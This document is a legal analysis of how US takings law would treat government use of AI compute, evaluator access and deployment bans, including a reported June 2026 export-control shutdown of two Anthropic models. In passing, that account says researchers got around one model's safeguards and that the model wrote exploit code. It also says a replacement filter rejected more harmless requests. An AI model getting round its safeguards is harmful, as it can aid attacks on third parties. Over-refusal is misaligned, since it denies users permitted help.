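A federal job run remotely brings no person or object into the data center. The developer keeps possession of its chips, decides where to install them, and repairs them when they fail. But while the job runs on a chip, the developer cannot use that chip for anything else, so it loses as much as if it had handed over the hardware.

Both sides can find support in the *Loretto* opinions. The majority noted that the case might have been different if New York had required landlords to install and own the cable themselves, since they would then have controlled where it went and how the company used it. The developer in this example has that kind of control. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that a landlord who owned the cable could still argue that a stranger was physically touching it by sending an electronic signal through it. He meant this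 as a criticism of the majority's rule, but a developer could make the same argument.

The closest precedent is probably *Bell Atlantic v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1994. The FCC had ordered local telephone companies to set aside space in their exchanges for their rivals' equipment. The court saw an obvious taking under *Loretto*, and it struck down this part of the order because Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to incur liability for compensation. It sent the case back for the FCC to consider virtual co-location, in which the telephone company owned and maintained equipment dedicated to a rival, and the rival could monitor and control its circuits remotely.

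Virtual co-location resembles federal computing jobs run remotely in most respects, and the FCC adopted it later that year. The court had not decided whether virtual co-location was a taking, and the question became much less important in 1996, when Congress expressly authorized physical co-location. *Bell Atlantic* helps a developer that has to house federal hardware, but the FCC's response shows how an agency might redesign its order to avoid the rule.

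*Gulf Power v. United States* (1999) concerned a federal law that gave cable and telephone companies a right to attach wires to utilities' poles. The Eleventh Circuit held that this was a physical taking, but that the law was valid because it provided for compensation. The wires were physical objects, so the case does not settle whether a computing job run remotely on a developer's chips is an occupation. The same court addressed the amount of compensation in *Alabama Power v. FCC* (2002), holding that a utility could claim more than its marginal cost only if a pole was full and the utility had another buyer or a better use for the space. A developer whose chips are all busy could probably meet that standard, but one that usually has a tenth of its chips idle might lose little more than the cost of the electricity.

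The government would rely on *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), in which the Supreme Court let California require a shopping center to admit people handing out leaflets. The Court applied *Penn Central* balancing and found no taking. Roberts distinguished the case in *Cedar Point* because the shopping center already welcomed some 25,000 visitors a day, whereas the farms were closed to the public. On that distinction, *PruneYard* fits a company that rents chips to any paying customer better than it fits a private training cluster. But unlike the leafleting, which displaced no shoppers, federal computing jobs would displace the developer's own work.

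A developer suing for compensation would also cite *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the decision on the pandemic eviction ban by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, whose rulings bind the Claims Court. The government argued that the landlords had invited their tenants in, as in *Yee*. The court answered that the park owners in *Yee* could still evict people who did not pay. It did not see how making a farm admit organizers occasionally could take away its right to exclude if making a landlord house tenants who pay nothing did not.

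An order forbidding a developer to cut off an agency that has stopped paying for computing would closely resemble the situation in *Darby*. The ruling also shows that a physical taking can occur even when nobody new enters the property. But the main difficulty remains, because the tenants in *Darby* were living in apartments.

*Darby* now looks secure within the Federal Circuit, which voted 7–3 in June 2025 not to rehear the case. The Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) requested an extension to November 3 to seek Supreme Court review, but the government let that deadline pass. In *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, an article from a landlords' trade association, Poist (2025) expects the two sides to negotiate a payment formula. However, the ruling decided only that the landlords had stated a valid claim, and the Ninth Circuit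 rejected a similar claim against Los Angeles in 2024.

Lawyers had already argued about electronic access in private disputes. Richard Epstein's *Cybertrespass* (2003) defended treating a server much like land, letting its owner exclude unwanted signals without proving damage. Mark Lemley's *Place and Cyberspace* (2003) objected that nobody enters a place by sending data to a computer, and that the comparison with land would give owners too much control over ordinary communication. Neither article was about takings, but a court that agreed with Epstein could easily extend *Cedar Point* to remote computing jobs, while one that agreed with Lemley probably would not.

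California's highest court took a middle position in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent emails to thousands of Intel workers. The court held that this was not a trespass because the messages neither damaged the computers nor impaired their operation, and it distinguished cases in which spam had used up a system's capacity. Federal jobs that fill 10,000 chips would also use up a great deal of capacity. The developer could therefore show that state law normally gives it a right to exclude such use, and the state-law right to exclude was an important step in the reasoning of *Cedar Point*. The developer would still have to persuade the court that electronic use counts as physical.

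The developer's argument is strongest if the order gives the government a fixed block of chips and lets it choose what to run on them. The government then controls the chips almost as fully as if it had seized the racks, and a court may hesitate to let it avoid paying just because it uses them over a network. The government has the better argument if the developer schedules the work itself, decides which machines to use and can move federal jobs to off-peak hours, because the order then looks more like a duty to provide a service. If a court found no physical taking, it would apply *Penn Central* balancing.

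### When the developer rents its compute

If the developer rents the 100,000 chips from a cloud provider and the government orders the provider to set aside 10,000 of them, the provider has a claim as the chips' owner. The developer may also have a claim, depending on whether its contract is more like the pier lease in *Duckett* or the steel contract in *Omnia*.

*International Paper v. United States* (1931) shows that a user's right can be property even if it falls short of ownership. A paper mill at Niagara Falls had a right to draw water from a power company's canal. The mill lost its water when the government requisitioned the company's output during the First World War, and the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's right to the water. A developer that has reserved identifiable machines can compare itself to the mill, but one that has only bought a quantity of computing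 time is still in Omnia's position.

The government could instead order the developer to let agencies run jobs under its cloud account. The provider would still receive its full fee and would have little basis for a complaint, while the developer would keep paying about $175 million a year for capacity it could not use. *Omnia* is less of an obstacle to the developer's claim in this case, because the government would be using the developer's contract for itself rather than ending it.

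### Federal plans for priority access

Existing federal plans mostly avoid these problems by relying on agreement. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Defense Department negotiate agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access during a national emergency. A company that signs such an agreement has no takings claim when the government uses its compute.

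The government could also issue priority orders without an agreement, for example under the Defense Production Act. Such an order normally lets the government buy ahead of other customers, so it is closer to the duty to serve than to the reserved racks.

The GAIN AI Act would have given priority to American companies instead of federal agencies by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to buyers in the United States before exporting them to certain countries. The Senate included the act in its defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill. The act would have restricted whom chipmakers could sell to without giving the government any chips, so it would not have been a physical taking.

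### Testing and evaluators inside the company

The government may want access to a developer's systems to examine a model before release. Under Executive Order 14409, this access is officially voluntary. Liu notes that as soon as the order appeared, policy advocates called on Congress to make the review mandatory. If Congress did so, the exception for permits and inspections would become important.

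Roberts wrote in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when the government attaches them to a license, permit or registration. His examples included inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear materials. Such conditions can be extensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and requires operators to give them free office space. Without a license to justify it, that requirement would closely resemble the physical occupation in *Loretto*.

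A developer would reply that under *Horne*, selling an ordinary product is not a benefit that the government may withhold until the seller gives up property. But the Court distinguished raisins from pesticides because pesticides are dangerous and the government may ask for safety information before it allows their sale. The outcome would therefore depend partly on what the government could prove about the models. It could much more easily defend requiring a license for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks than for every chatbot above a certain size.

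The testing would also have to be proportionate to the danger. Suppose evaluators use 500 chips for 30 days, which costs the developer $720,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the tests bear directly on whether the model is safe to release. This would probably satisfy both *Nollan* and *Dolan*. If the agency kept the access after the tests and used the model for its own intelligence work, the nexus would disappear. A demand for 10,000 chips for a year would be hard to justify as testing.

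If no license exists and an agency orders a developer to admit evaluators to its offices every working day, the order closely resembles the regulation in *Cedar Point*, because it gives the evaluators a continuing right to enter premises that are closed to the public. The government might call this a search, but the exception for searches covers only those that comply with the Fourth Amendment, which often requires a warrant or at least a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A single visit under a warrant would qualify much more easily than daily access.

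Evaluators who only send questions to the model from their own offices raise the same dispute as remote federal computing jobs, although they use far less capacity. If they find that the model is too dangerous to release and the government bans it, the developer keeps exclusive possession of its chips, offices and weights, so the rule on physical takings does not apply to the ban.

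## Deployment bans and the total-wipeout rule

If the government bans a developer's model, the developer can qualify for automatic compensation only under the total-wipeout rule. The rule is narrow because it requires the owner to lose all economic use of the property, and the Supreme Court has never applied it to anything except land.

### The beachfront lots

In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two lots on a barrier island in South Carolina, where he planned to build two houses like the ones next door. He needed no permit at the time. Two years later the state passed the Beachfront Management Act, which barred any habitable building on the lots. A trial court found that the ban had made them worthless and awarded him about $1.2 million. The state's highest court reversed. Lucas had not disputed the legislature's finding that new construction damaged the beaches, and the court held that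 a law preventing serious public harm never requires compensation.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled for the landowner, holding that a regulation denying all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, whatever public interest it serves. Justice Scalia's majority opinion gave three reasons. He suggested that, to the owner, such a regulation may be no different from losing the land. Such regulations are also rare, so the government can afford to compensate owners. And when a state makes an owner leave land empty, there is a greater risk that it is getting a public benefit, such as a nature reserve, while claiming to prevent harm.

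Scalia thought that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so the rule would mean nothing if that description were enough to avoid payment. He allowed a narrower exception for uses that were already unlawful under the state's law of property and nuisance. Under this exception, a lakebed owner cannot demand compensation when refused permission for a landfill that would flood the neighbors, and neither can a company that has to remove a nuclear plant from an earthquake fault. A court applying the exception weighs the harm, the social value of the activity and how easily each side could avoid the problem. If similar owners may continue the same use, it was probably lawful before the restriction.

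The government might be able to use the exception against a model that gives amateurs working instructions for attacking a water system, if no safeguard can prevent the model from doing so. This would be much harder if rival models with the same abilities stayed on sale. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result in *Lucas*, thought nuisance law was too narrow a basis for regulation in a complex society. He would have asked whether the loss defeated the owner's reasonable expectations, a test that gives the government more room to deal with new dangers.

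South Carolina could not show that the houses would have been unlawful before 1988. It bought the lots in a settlement and then resold them for building.

### Whether the rule covers anything except land

Scalia added a warning that is important for AI developers. He wrote that because states have long controlled commerce closely, an owner of personal property "ought to be aware" that new regulation might make it economically worthless. He limited the warning to property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. His example was *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Court let the government forbid the sale of eagle feathers that traders had acquired legally. The traders could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them.

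A developer could reply that the passage was not necessary to decide a case about land, or that a model has uses other than sale, since the company's own researchers can work with it. But a model that is still useful for research has not lost all its economic use, so the second reply undermines the developer's claim. *Horne*, the raisin case, does not help much either, because it gave personal property the same protection as land against physical appropriation but left the warning about regulation in place.

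Lower courts disagree about how far the rule extends, most clearly in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the Massachusetts tobacco case. The state required manufacturers to list each brand's ingredients by relative amount and could then publish the lists. Musser explains that the two judges who found a taking gave different reasons. One thought the *Lucas* rule applied because publishing a trade secret wipes it out completely. The other thought the rule covered only land but found a taking under *Penn Central* balancing.

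Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, used a three-part balancing test and found a taking. Bruce Selya also found a taking but wrote separately because of his "doubts about the analysis" (Selya, in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*). Kermit Lipez dissented but agreed with Torruella on the test (Holland & Knight, 2004), so two of the three judges supported balancing. Selya's approach would help a developer that had to publish its weights, but not obviously one that had to withdraw a model.

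Rulings on banned firearm accessories mostly favor the government. In 2018 the Third Circuit found no taking when New Jersey banned large-capacity magazines, because owners could modify and keep using them. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge to Maryland's ban on devices that make rifles fire faster. It held that the *Lucas* rule does not cover personal property and that Maryland had not appropriated the devices because the ban did not require owners to hand them over. One judge dissented on the takings claim.

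The Federal Circuit's main ruling on such devices concerned bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to fire it rapidly. After a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, the Justice Department classified them as machine guns, which federal law already banned, and owners had to destroy or surrender them. The Claims Court dismissed a claim for compensation because the rule protected public safety. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit affirmed for a narrower reason. The owners had accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that the rule was a valid reading of the ban, and the court held that the ban had always limited their title. Judge Evan Wallach agreed only with the result. According to Fed Circuit Blog, he worried that borrowing this exception from *Lucas* might also extend that case's protections to dangerous weapons.

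The Supreme Court then decided in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns. The Court of Federal Claims (June 2026) revisited a companion case that had ended in 2022 and described how *Cargill* had unsettled it. If the statute never covered bump stocks, it is hard to see how it limited anyone's title to them.

*McCutchen* offers little support for banning, without compensation, a model that was lawful when it was released. Congress had specifically prohibited machine guns decades before the bump-stock rule, but no federal statute similarly prohibits dangerous models. The government might cite its general power over exports, but the court in *McCutchen* assumed that the rule rested on a valid reading of the law, so this argument would fail if the export statute did not cover the model.

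A recent ruling on TikTok shows how a court might treat a ban on a digital product without deciding whether the *Lucas* rule applies only to land. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that this was a total wipeout because China would not let the company export the algorithm that recommends videos. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim in December 2024 because TikTok could still sell its other code, its brand and its user base. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later but addressed only the First Amendment question.

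### The whole against which a court measures the loss

Most total-wipeout claims fail because the owner has something valuable left, and how much is left depends on what the court counts as the property. In *Penn Central*, New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner argued that it had lost all of its airspace. The Supreme Court refused to treat the airspace as separate property and considered the whole site, including the working railroad station.

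*Keystone Bituminous Coal v. DeBenedictis* (1987) shows how much this choice matters. A Pennsylvania law, much like the one in *Mahon*, required mining companies to leave about 27 million tons of coal in the ground to support the surface. If the Court had treated those tons as the whole property, the companies would have lost all of it. The Court instead counted all the coal in their mines, less than 2 percent of which had to stay in the ground, and found no taking.

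In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Court considered when separate pieces of property form one unit. The Murr family owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, one with a cabin and one empty. Local rules prevented them from selling or developing the empty lot separately. An appraisal valued that lot at $398,000 if it could be built on and $40,000 if it could not, a loss of 90 percent. But the two lots together were worth $698,300 under the rules, compared with $771,000 as two building sites, a loss of 9 percent.

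The Court treated the lots as one unit and found no taking. It considered how state and local law treated the land, the land's physical characteristics, and how the restriction affected the value of the owner's other property. For example, keeping the second lot empty gave the cabin more privacy. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that the legal boundaries between lots should normally define the unit. He feared that a flexible test would let the government combine properties until any loss looked small.

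Consider an invented developer worth $400 billion, of which its newest model accounts for $140 billion. The government bans the model indefinitely, but the developer may still use it for internal research and government work. Those uses are worth $14 billion. The size of the loss depends on the unit:

| Unit of property | Value before the ban | Value after the ban | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to sell the model commercially | $126 billion | $0 | 100% |
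| The newest model | $140 billion | $14 billion | 90% |
| The whole company | $400 billion | $274 billion | 31.5% |

The developer would prefer the first row, but *Andrus* largely rules it out. The traders in that case had lost the whole right to sell their feathers, and the Court treated that right as one of several that come with ownership. If losing one such right counted as a total loss, an owner could describe almost any restriction that way.

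No court has decided what the unit is for an AI company, so the choice between the other rows is open. The developer would argue that the model is a distinct set of files with its own name, price and customer contracts. The government would reply that the company's models share code, training data, chips and researchers, and that customers who lose one model often move to another from the same company. The developer may also be able to use the banned model to train its successor. These last three points fit the *Murr* factors fairly well and favor treating the whole company as the unit.

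But owners sometimes persuade a court to use a smaller unit. In *Lost Tree Village v. United States* (2015), a company that had developed a large community on the Florida coast wanted to fill wetlands on a leftover plot of about five acres, and the Army Corps of Engineers refused. The Federal Circuit had already held that the plot was its own unit, because the company had treated it separately from the rest of the development. The refusal reduced the plot's value from about $4.2 million to $27,500. The court found a total wipeout because no economic use of the land remained, even though it could still be sold for that price. An AI developer would have a better claim to a smaller unit if, well before the ban, it had put the model in a separate subsidiary with its own investors.

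Even if the hypothetical developer wins this argument, it keeps $14 billion of value from real uses, so its loss is not total. *Lucas* acknowledged that an owner who loses 95 percent may receive nothing while one who loses everything is paid in full. A total loss would require a much broader order, such as one to delete the weights. That order would wipe out 100 percent of the model's value but 35 percent of the company's, so whether the loss was total would depend on which of the two the court treated as the relevant property. The developer would also have to persuade the court that the rule covers more than land.

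If a startup's only asset is one model, it makes no difference whether a court measures the loss against the model or the whole company. An order to delete that model could wipe out the whole company.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

The United States has forced a leading model out of public use once, in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense.

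Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not comply, and a formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

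The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on technology essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the letter required a license for access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees and people living in the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

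Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had treated remote access to software as outside export control. Fable's users send questions and receive answers but never see the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model. The government could respond that rivals can train a copy on a large number of answers. Under *Darby*, a good-faith misreading of the export laws would not by itself defeat a claim for compensation.

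The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the bypass as narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, the government would struggle to use the nuisance exception from *Lucas*, because the government let other companies continue the same use.

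David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A White House official called the controls "a last resort" (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

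The department began to relax the controls on June 26, when it let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the rest on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter, which listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return: look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

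Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but rejected more harmless requests. It promised the government early access to important new models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Because Anthropic offered the compute as part of a broader agreement, it would struggle to claim later that the government had taken that compute.

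### Who caused the full shutdown

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for Americans too. In a suit for compensation, the government would argue that the company chose to do this, so the government is not responsible for the business Anthropic lost from American customers.

Anthropic said it shut down fully because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The June 26 exemption supports this account. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also had to cover the trusted partners' foreign employees, which suggests that a ban on foreign nationals disrupts American customers as well. The government had earlier demanded that Anthropic withdraw both models, which makes it harder to present the full shutdown as a surprise. But that demand was oral, and Anthropic acted only after it received the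 narrower written order.

A court would probably attribute the immediate shutdown to the order, because the company had no other practical way to comply that evening. The government's argument gets stronger with time, since a company can build an identity check or reopen access to customers whose status it has verified.

Suppose the invented developer earns $100 million a day from its model, $60 million of it from foreign nationals, and shuts the model down for 18 days after a similar order. If it would have needed five days to build a reliable check, the order cost it $1.08 billion in foreign business and $200 million in American business. The government could blame the remaining $520 million in lost American business on the developer's failure to reopen. These figures measure the effect of the order, not the value of the property taken.

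Anthropic has not publicly brought a takings claim. Such a claim would be difficult because the controls were brief and ended by agreement. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale throughout. If a court decided that access to a model is an export, the loss of foreign customers would also look much like Mitchell Arms's loss of its import permits.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it asked a federal district court to vacate the order and stop its enforcement, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which probably left the court little to stop. A claim for compensation would not have been promising either, because the government had regulated Anthropic, and Legion lost the benefit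 of its contract as a result, much as Omnia lost its steel.

### Temporary bans

An 18-day shutdown is far too short to count as a total wipeout under *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In that case, the agency stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake from pollution. The landowners argued that the agency owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that period.

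The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that ownership of land extends over time as well as space. A court that looked only at the 32 months would divide the property into segments, just as the owner of Grand Central had tried to do with its airspace. Land under a temporary ban keeps much of its value because the owner can build later. *Penn Central* balancing therefore applies. Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but he declined to make that a fixed limit.

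Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that a government could now avoid *Lucas* by calling a ban temporary. He pointed out that the ban in *Lucas* had lasted only about two years before the state changed the law. That ban, however, was permanent when South Carolina passed it. If a court finds that a ban was a taking, the government can lift it but must still pay for the time it was in force, as the Court held in *First English v. County of Los Angeles* (1987).

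The order to Anthropic applied "until further notice," so it was neither clearly temporary nor clearly permanent. It had no end date, but the company could apply for a license and the government could reconsider. A court would probably treat such an order as temporary while talks were continuing. It might also ask whether the developer had applied for a license, because it cannot easily judge the loss until the agency has made a final decision. This objection would weaken the longer the agency left an application unanswered.

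However, the reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* applies less well to AI models than to land. A beach lot can still be built on after 32 months, but by then a frontier model will have many better competitors. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects to earn almost all of its model's commercial value within 18 months of release. A six-month ban at the start would use up a third of that period, and a 32-month ban would outlast it. The developer could argue that the longer ban is effectively permanent, as it would be for a tenant with an 18-month lease.

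This argument makes economic sense but has limited legal support. The model might still have some value in research or in training its successor. The Federal Circuit has also tolerated long delays. In *Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004), an oil company waited 45 months for permission to drill near a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. The court applied *Tahoe-Sierra* and found no taking. The model's short life would probably matter more in *Penn Central* balancing than under the total-wipeout rule.

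### Bills that would let the government block deployment

The most direct proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

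The bill would block deployment by developers that refuse to cooperate, but it does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer could therefore avoid the ban by taking part, which would make a total-wipeout claim very weak. A claim based on the secrets it had to hand over would be more plausible, especially if the government later disclosed them or used them for another purpose. The bill would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight, with options that could include nationalization if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

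The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The narrower Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access by foreign persons to technology already subject to export rules. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Mayer Brown discussed it at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that the department does not yet have the power it used against Anthropic. If Congress passed it, a developer would have a weaker claim that foreigners' access to its models had never depended on the government's permission. The bill would not give the department any general power to block sales to Americans.

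## Measuring the economic loss from a ban

A developer that does not qualify for automatic compensation can still rely on *Penn Central* balancing. It will usually begin with the first factor, economic impact, which is the size of its loss. The same ban can look ruinous or trivial depending on how the court measures the loss and what it compares the loss with.

### The tower above Grand Central

In August 1967 New York City designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark. Its owner, the Penn Central railroad company, then needed a city commission's approval to change the exterior. Five months later Penn Central leased the space above the terminal to a property company planning an office tower. The tenant promised $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards. The project would have displaced shops paying up to $1 million a year in rent, so Penn Central expected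 to gain at least $2 million a year once the tower was built.

The commission rejected two designs. One put a 55-story tower on the terminal's roof, which the commission called "nothing more than an aesthetic joke." The other required tearing down part of the facade. Penn Central then sued without proposing anything smaller.

In *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the city. It admitted that it had never found a "set formula" for these cases and listed the factors that courts still use. On economic impact, Penn Central had conceded that the terminal could earn a reasonable return as it was. It had also conceded that its unused building rights were still valuable, because city law let the company transfer them to nearby lots, several of which it owned. The Court said that these rights reduced the burden even if they would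 not have been full compensation.

In Penn Central, the Supreme Court said that a fall in value does not establish a taking by itself. It had earlier upheld a zoning law that cut the value of land by 75 percent and a ban on a brickyard that cut it by 87.5 percent. A developer that still earns a good return from its older models while the government blocks its newest one is in much the same position as Penn Central.

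### Market value and return

Courts have measured economic impact in two ways, and the choice between them decided a long legal dispute over eggs. They can compare the property's market value with and without the restriction, or they can compare the owner's earnings from the property, measured as profit or as a return on investment.

Rose Acre Farms sold table eggs, which people buy in their shells. In 1990 officials traced salmonella outbreaks to three of its farms. For 25 months, government rules barred the company from selling eggs from the affected hen houses as table eggs, so it sold them for less to plants that break and pasteurize them. About 43 percent of the three farms' eggs went to these plants.

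This reduced the market value of the farms' eggs by 10.6 percent, or about 6 cents a dozen. The profit margin on eggs is thin, so a profit of just under 5 percent became a loss of about 6 percent. The Claims Court calculated that the company's return had fallen by 219 percent. It found a taking and awarded about $5.4 million plus interest and fees.

The Federal Circuit reversed in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009). In 2004, it had suggested in the same case that return might be the better measure for a going business. It now called that suggestion "unfortunate dicta," meaning a comment unnecessary to the decision, and gave most weight to market value. Nearly all the precedents used market value, so the Claims Court had nothing to compare its 219 percent figure with.

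The court also showed how much a return-based figure depends on the starting margin. If a product costs $3 to make and a regulation cuts its price from $5 to $3, the owner loses all of its profit and 40 percent of the product's value. A cut from $3.02 to $3 also eliminates the profit but takes less than 1 percent of the value. A return-based calculation stops making sense if the owner was already losing money, which matters for developers that spend more on training and compute than they earn.

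The 2009 ruling leaves open the use of return-based figures for some kinds of property. The court treated the eggs as the unit of property, and eggs have an easily observed market price. An AI model does not, so a developer might persuade a court to look at earnings too. But the court noted that it would have had to consider the profits from Rose Acre's six unaffected farms if the unit had been the business. A developer that asks a court to look at its whole business should expect the court to consider profits from its unaffected operations.

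### The housing loan cases

*Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003) is the precedent that helps owners most on economic impact. Private owners had built low-rent apartments with forty-year, government-insured mortgages. In return they accepted rent limits, but the loan terms let them repay early after twenty years and leave the program. Congress passed laws in 1988 and 1990 that largely blocked early repayment, then restored the right in 1996.

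The Federal Circuit compared the owners' annual return on their equity, about 0.3 percent, with the 8.5 percent they could have earned by investing the same money in safe bonds. The court treated the difference as a 96 percent loss and found a taking.

Four years later, in *Cienega Gardens v. US* (2007), the same court threw out a Claims Court award to another group of owners in the program. It held that the Claims Court should have compared the temporary loss with the property's value over its whole remaining life, and should have subtracted benefits the new laws gave the owners. A dissenting judge objected that the Federal Circuit had already decided in 2003 that these laws caused a temporary taking.

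The change of method greatly affects the measured loss. Suppose a building would earn $1 million a year for forty years, and a law takes away 90 percent of that income for the first five. The loss is 90 percent measured over those five years alone, but about 11 percent measured over all forty, or about 30 percent if the court discounts later income at 8 percent a year.

In *CCA Associates v. US* (2011), an apartment owner in the same program had lost 18 percent by the 2007 method. The Claims Court found a taking, but the Federal Circuit reversed. It said it was bound by the 2007 method and held that an 18 percent loss was not enough for a temporary taking.

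An article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, *Federal Circuit's Economic Failings Undo the Penn Central Test*, accuses the court of a "flip-flop." It argues that the court borrowed the rule that property is measured over its whole life from *Tahoe-Sierra*, which concerned total losses of value, and applied valuation methods that do not suit temporary losses. The criticism is serious because under the 2007 method almost no short restriction on a long-lived asset can have a large economic impact. But the method binds the Claims Court, so a developer would have to accept it or distinguish it.

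### Barges and an airport terminal

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Congress required oil tankers and barges to have double hulls and set dates for retiring those with single hulls. Maritrans, which carried oil along the American coast, sued over 37 of its barges, and the courts ruled on the merits of its claims for eight. The courts agreed that Maritrans had reasonably expected to use those barges for decades more.

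Maritrans still lost its claim for those eight barges in *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003). The law had reduced their value by only 13.1 percent. Maritrans had sold five of them for nearly what they originally cost and collected $7.8 million in insurance on a sixth after a collision. It had fitted double hulls to the other two, at about $14 million each, and could keep using them. Maritrans argued that it had lost all of each barge's working life after the retirement date, but the court refused to consider those years separately.

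*Love Terminal Partners v. United States* (2018) addressed what starting value a court should use to measure a loss. The owners held leases on a small terminal at Love Field, a Dallas airport where federal law had long restricted flights. In 2006 a new law carried out a local deal to reduce the number of gates, which meant tearing down their terminal. The Claims Court awarded the owners $133.5 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed. Under the old restrictions, the terminal had never earned enough to cover its costs. The court would not count its supposed value because that value came from the hope that Congress would lift those restrictions.

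The government might cite *Love Terminal* against a developer whose model has never made a profit. The comparison is weak if investors value the model because they expect lawful sales to grow, but stronger if much of the value depends on a change in the law, such as an end to restrictions on sales to China.

### How large a loss has to be

No fixed percentage of lost value determines whether a regulation is a taking. The Federal Circuit rejected such a threshold in *Yancey v. United States* (1990), in which a quarantine against bird flu led a couple to sell healthy breeding turkeys for meat. They lost 77 percent of the flock's value, and the court found a taking even though courts had denied compensation to owners with larger percentage losses.

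Results also vary in wetlands cases. In *Walcek v. United States*, the owners of a coastal plot in Delaware lost about 60 percent of its value and received no compensation. In *Florida Rock v. United States*, a mining company that could not get a permit to dig limestone lost about 73 percent of its land's value, and the Court of Federal Claims found a taking in 1999.

| Case | Property | Loss | Taking? |
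|---|---|---|---|
| *Rose Acre* (2009) | Eggs from three farms | 10.6% of value | No |
| *Maritrans* (2003) | Eight oil barges | 13.1% of value | No |
| *CCA Associates* (2011) | Apartment building | 18% | No |
| *Walcek* (2002) | Coastal wetlands | About 60% of value | No |
| *Florida Rock* (1999) | Land with limestone | About 73% of value | Yes |
| *Yancey* (1990) | Turkey flock | 77% of value | Yes |
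| *Cienega Gardens* (2003) | Apartment buildings | 96% of return | Yes |

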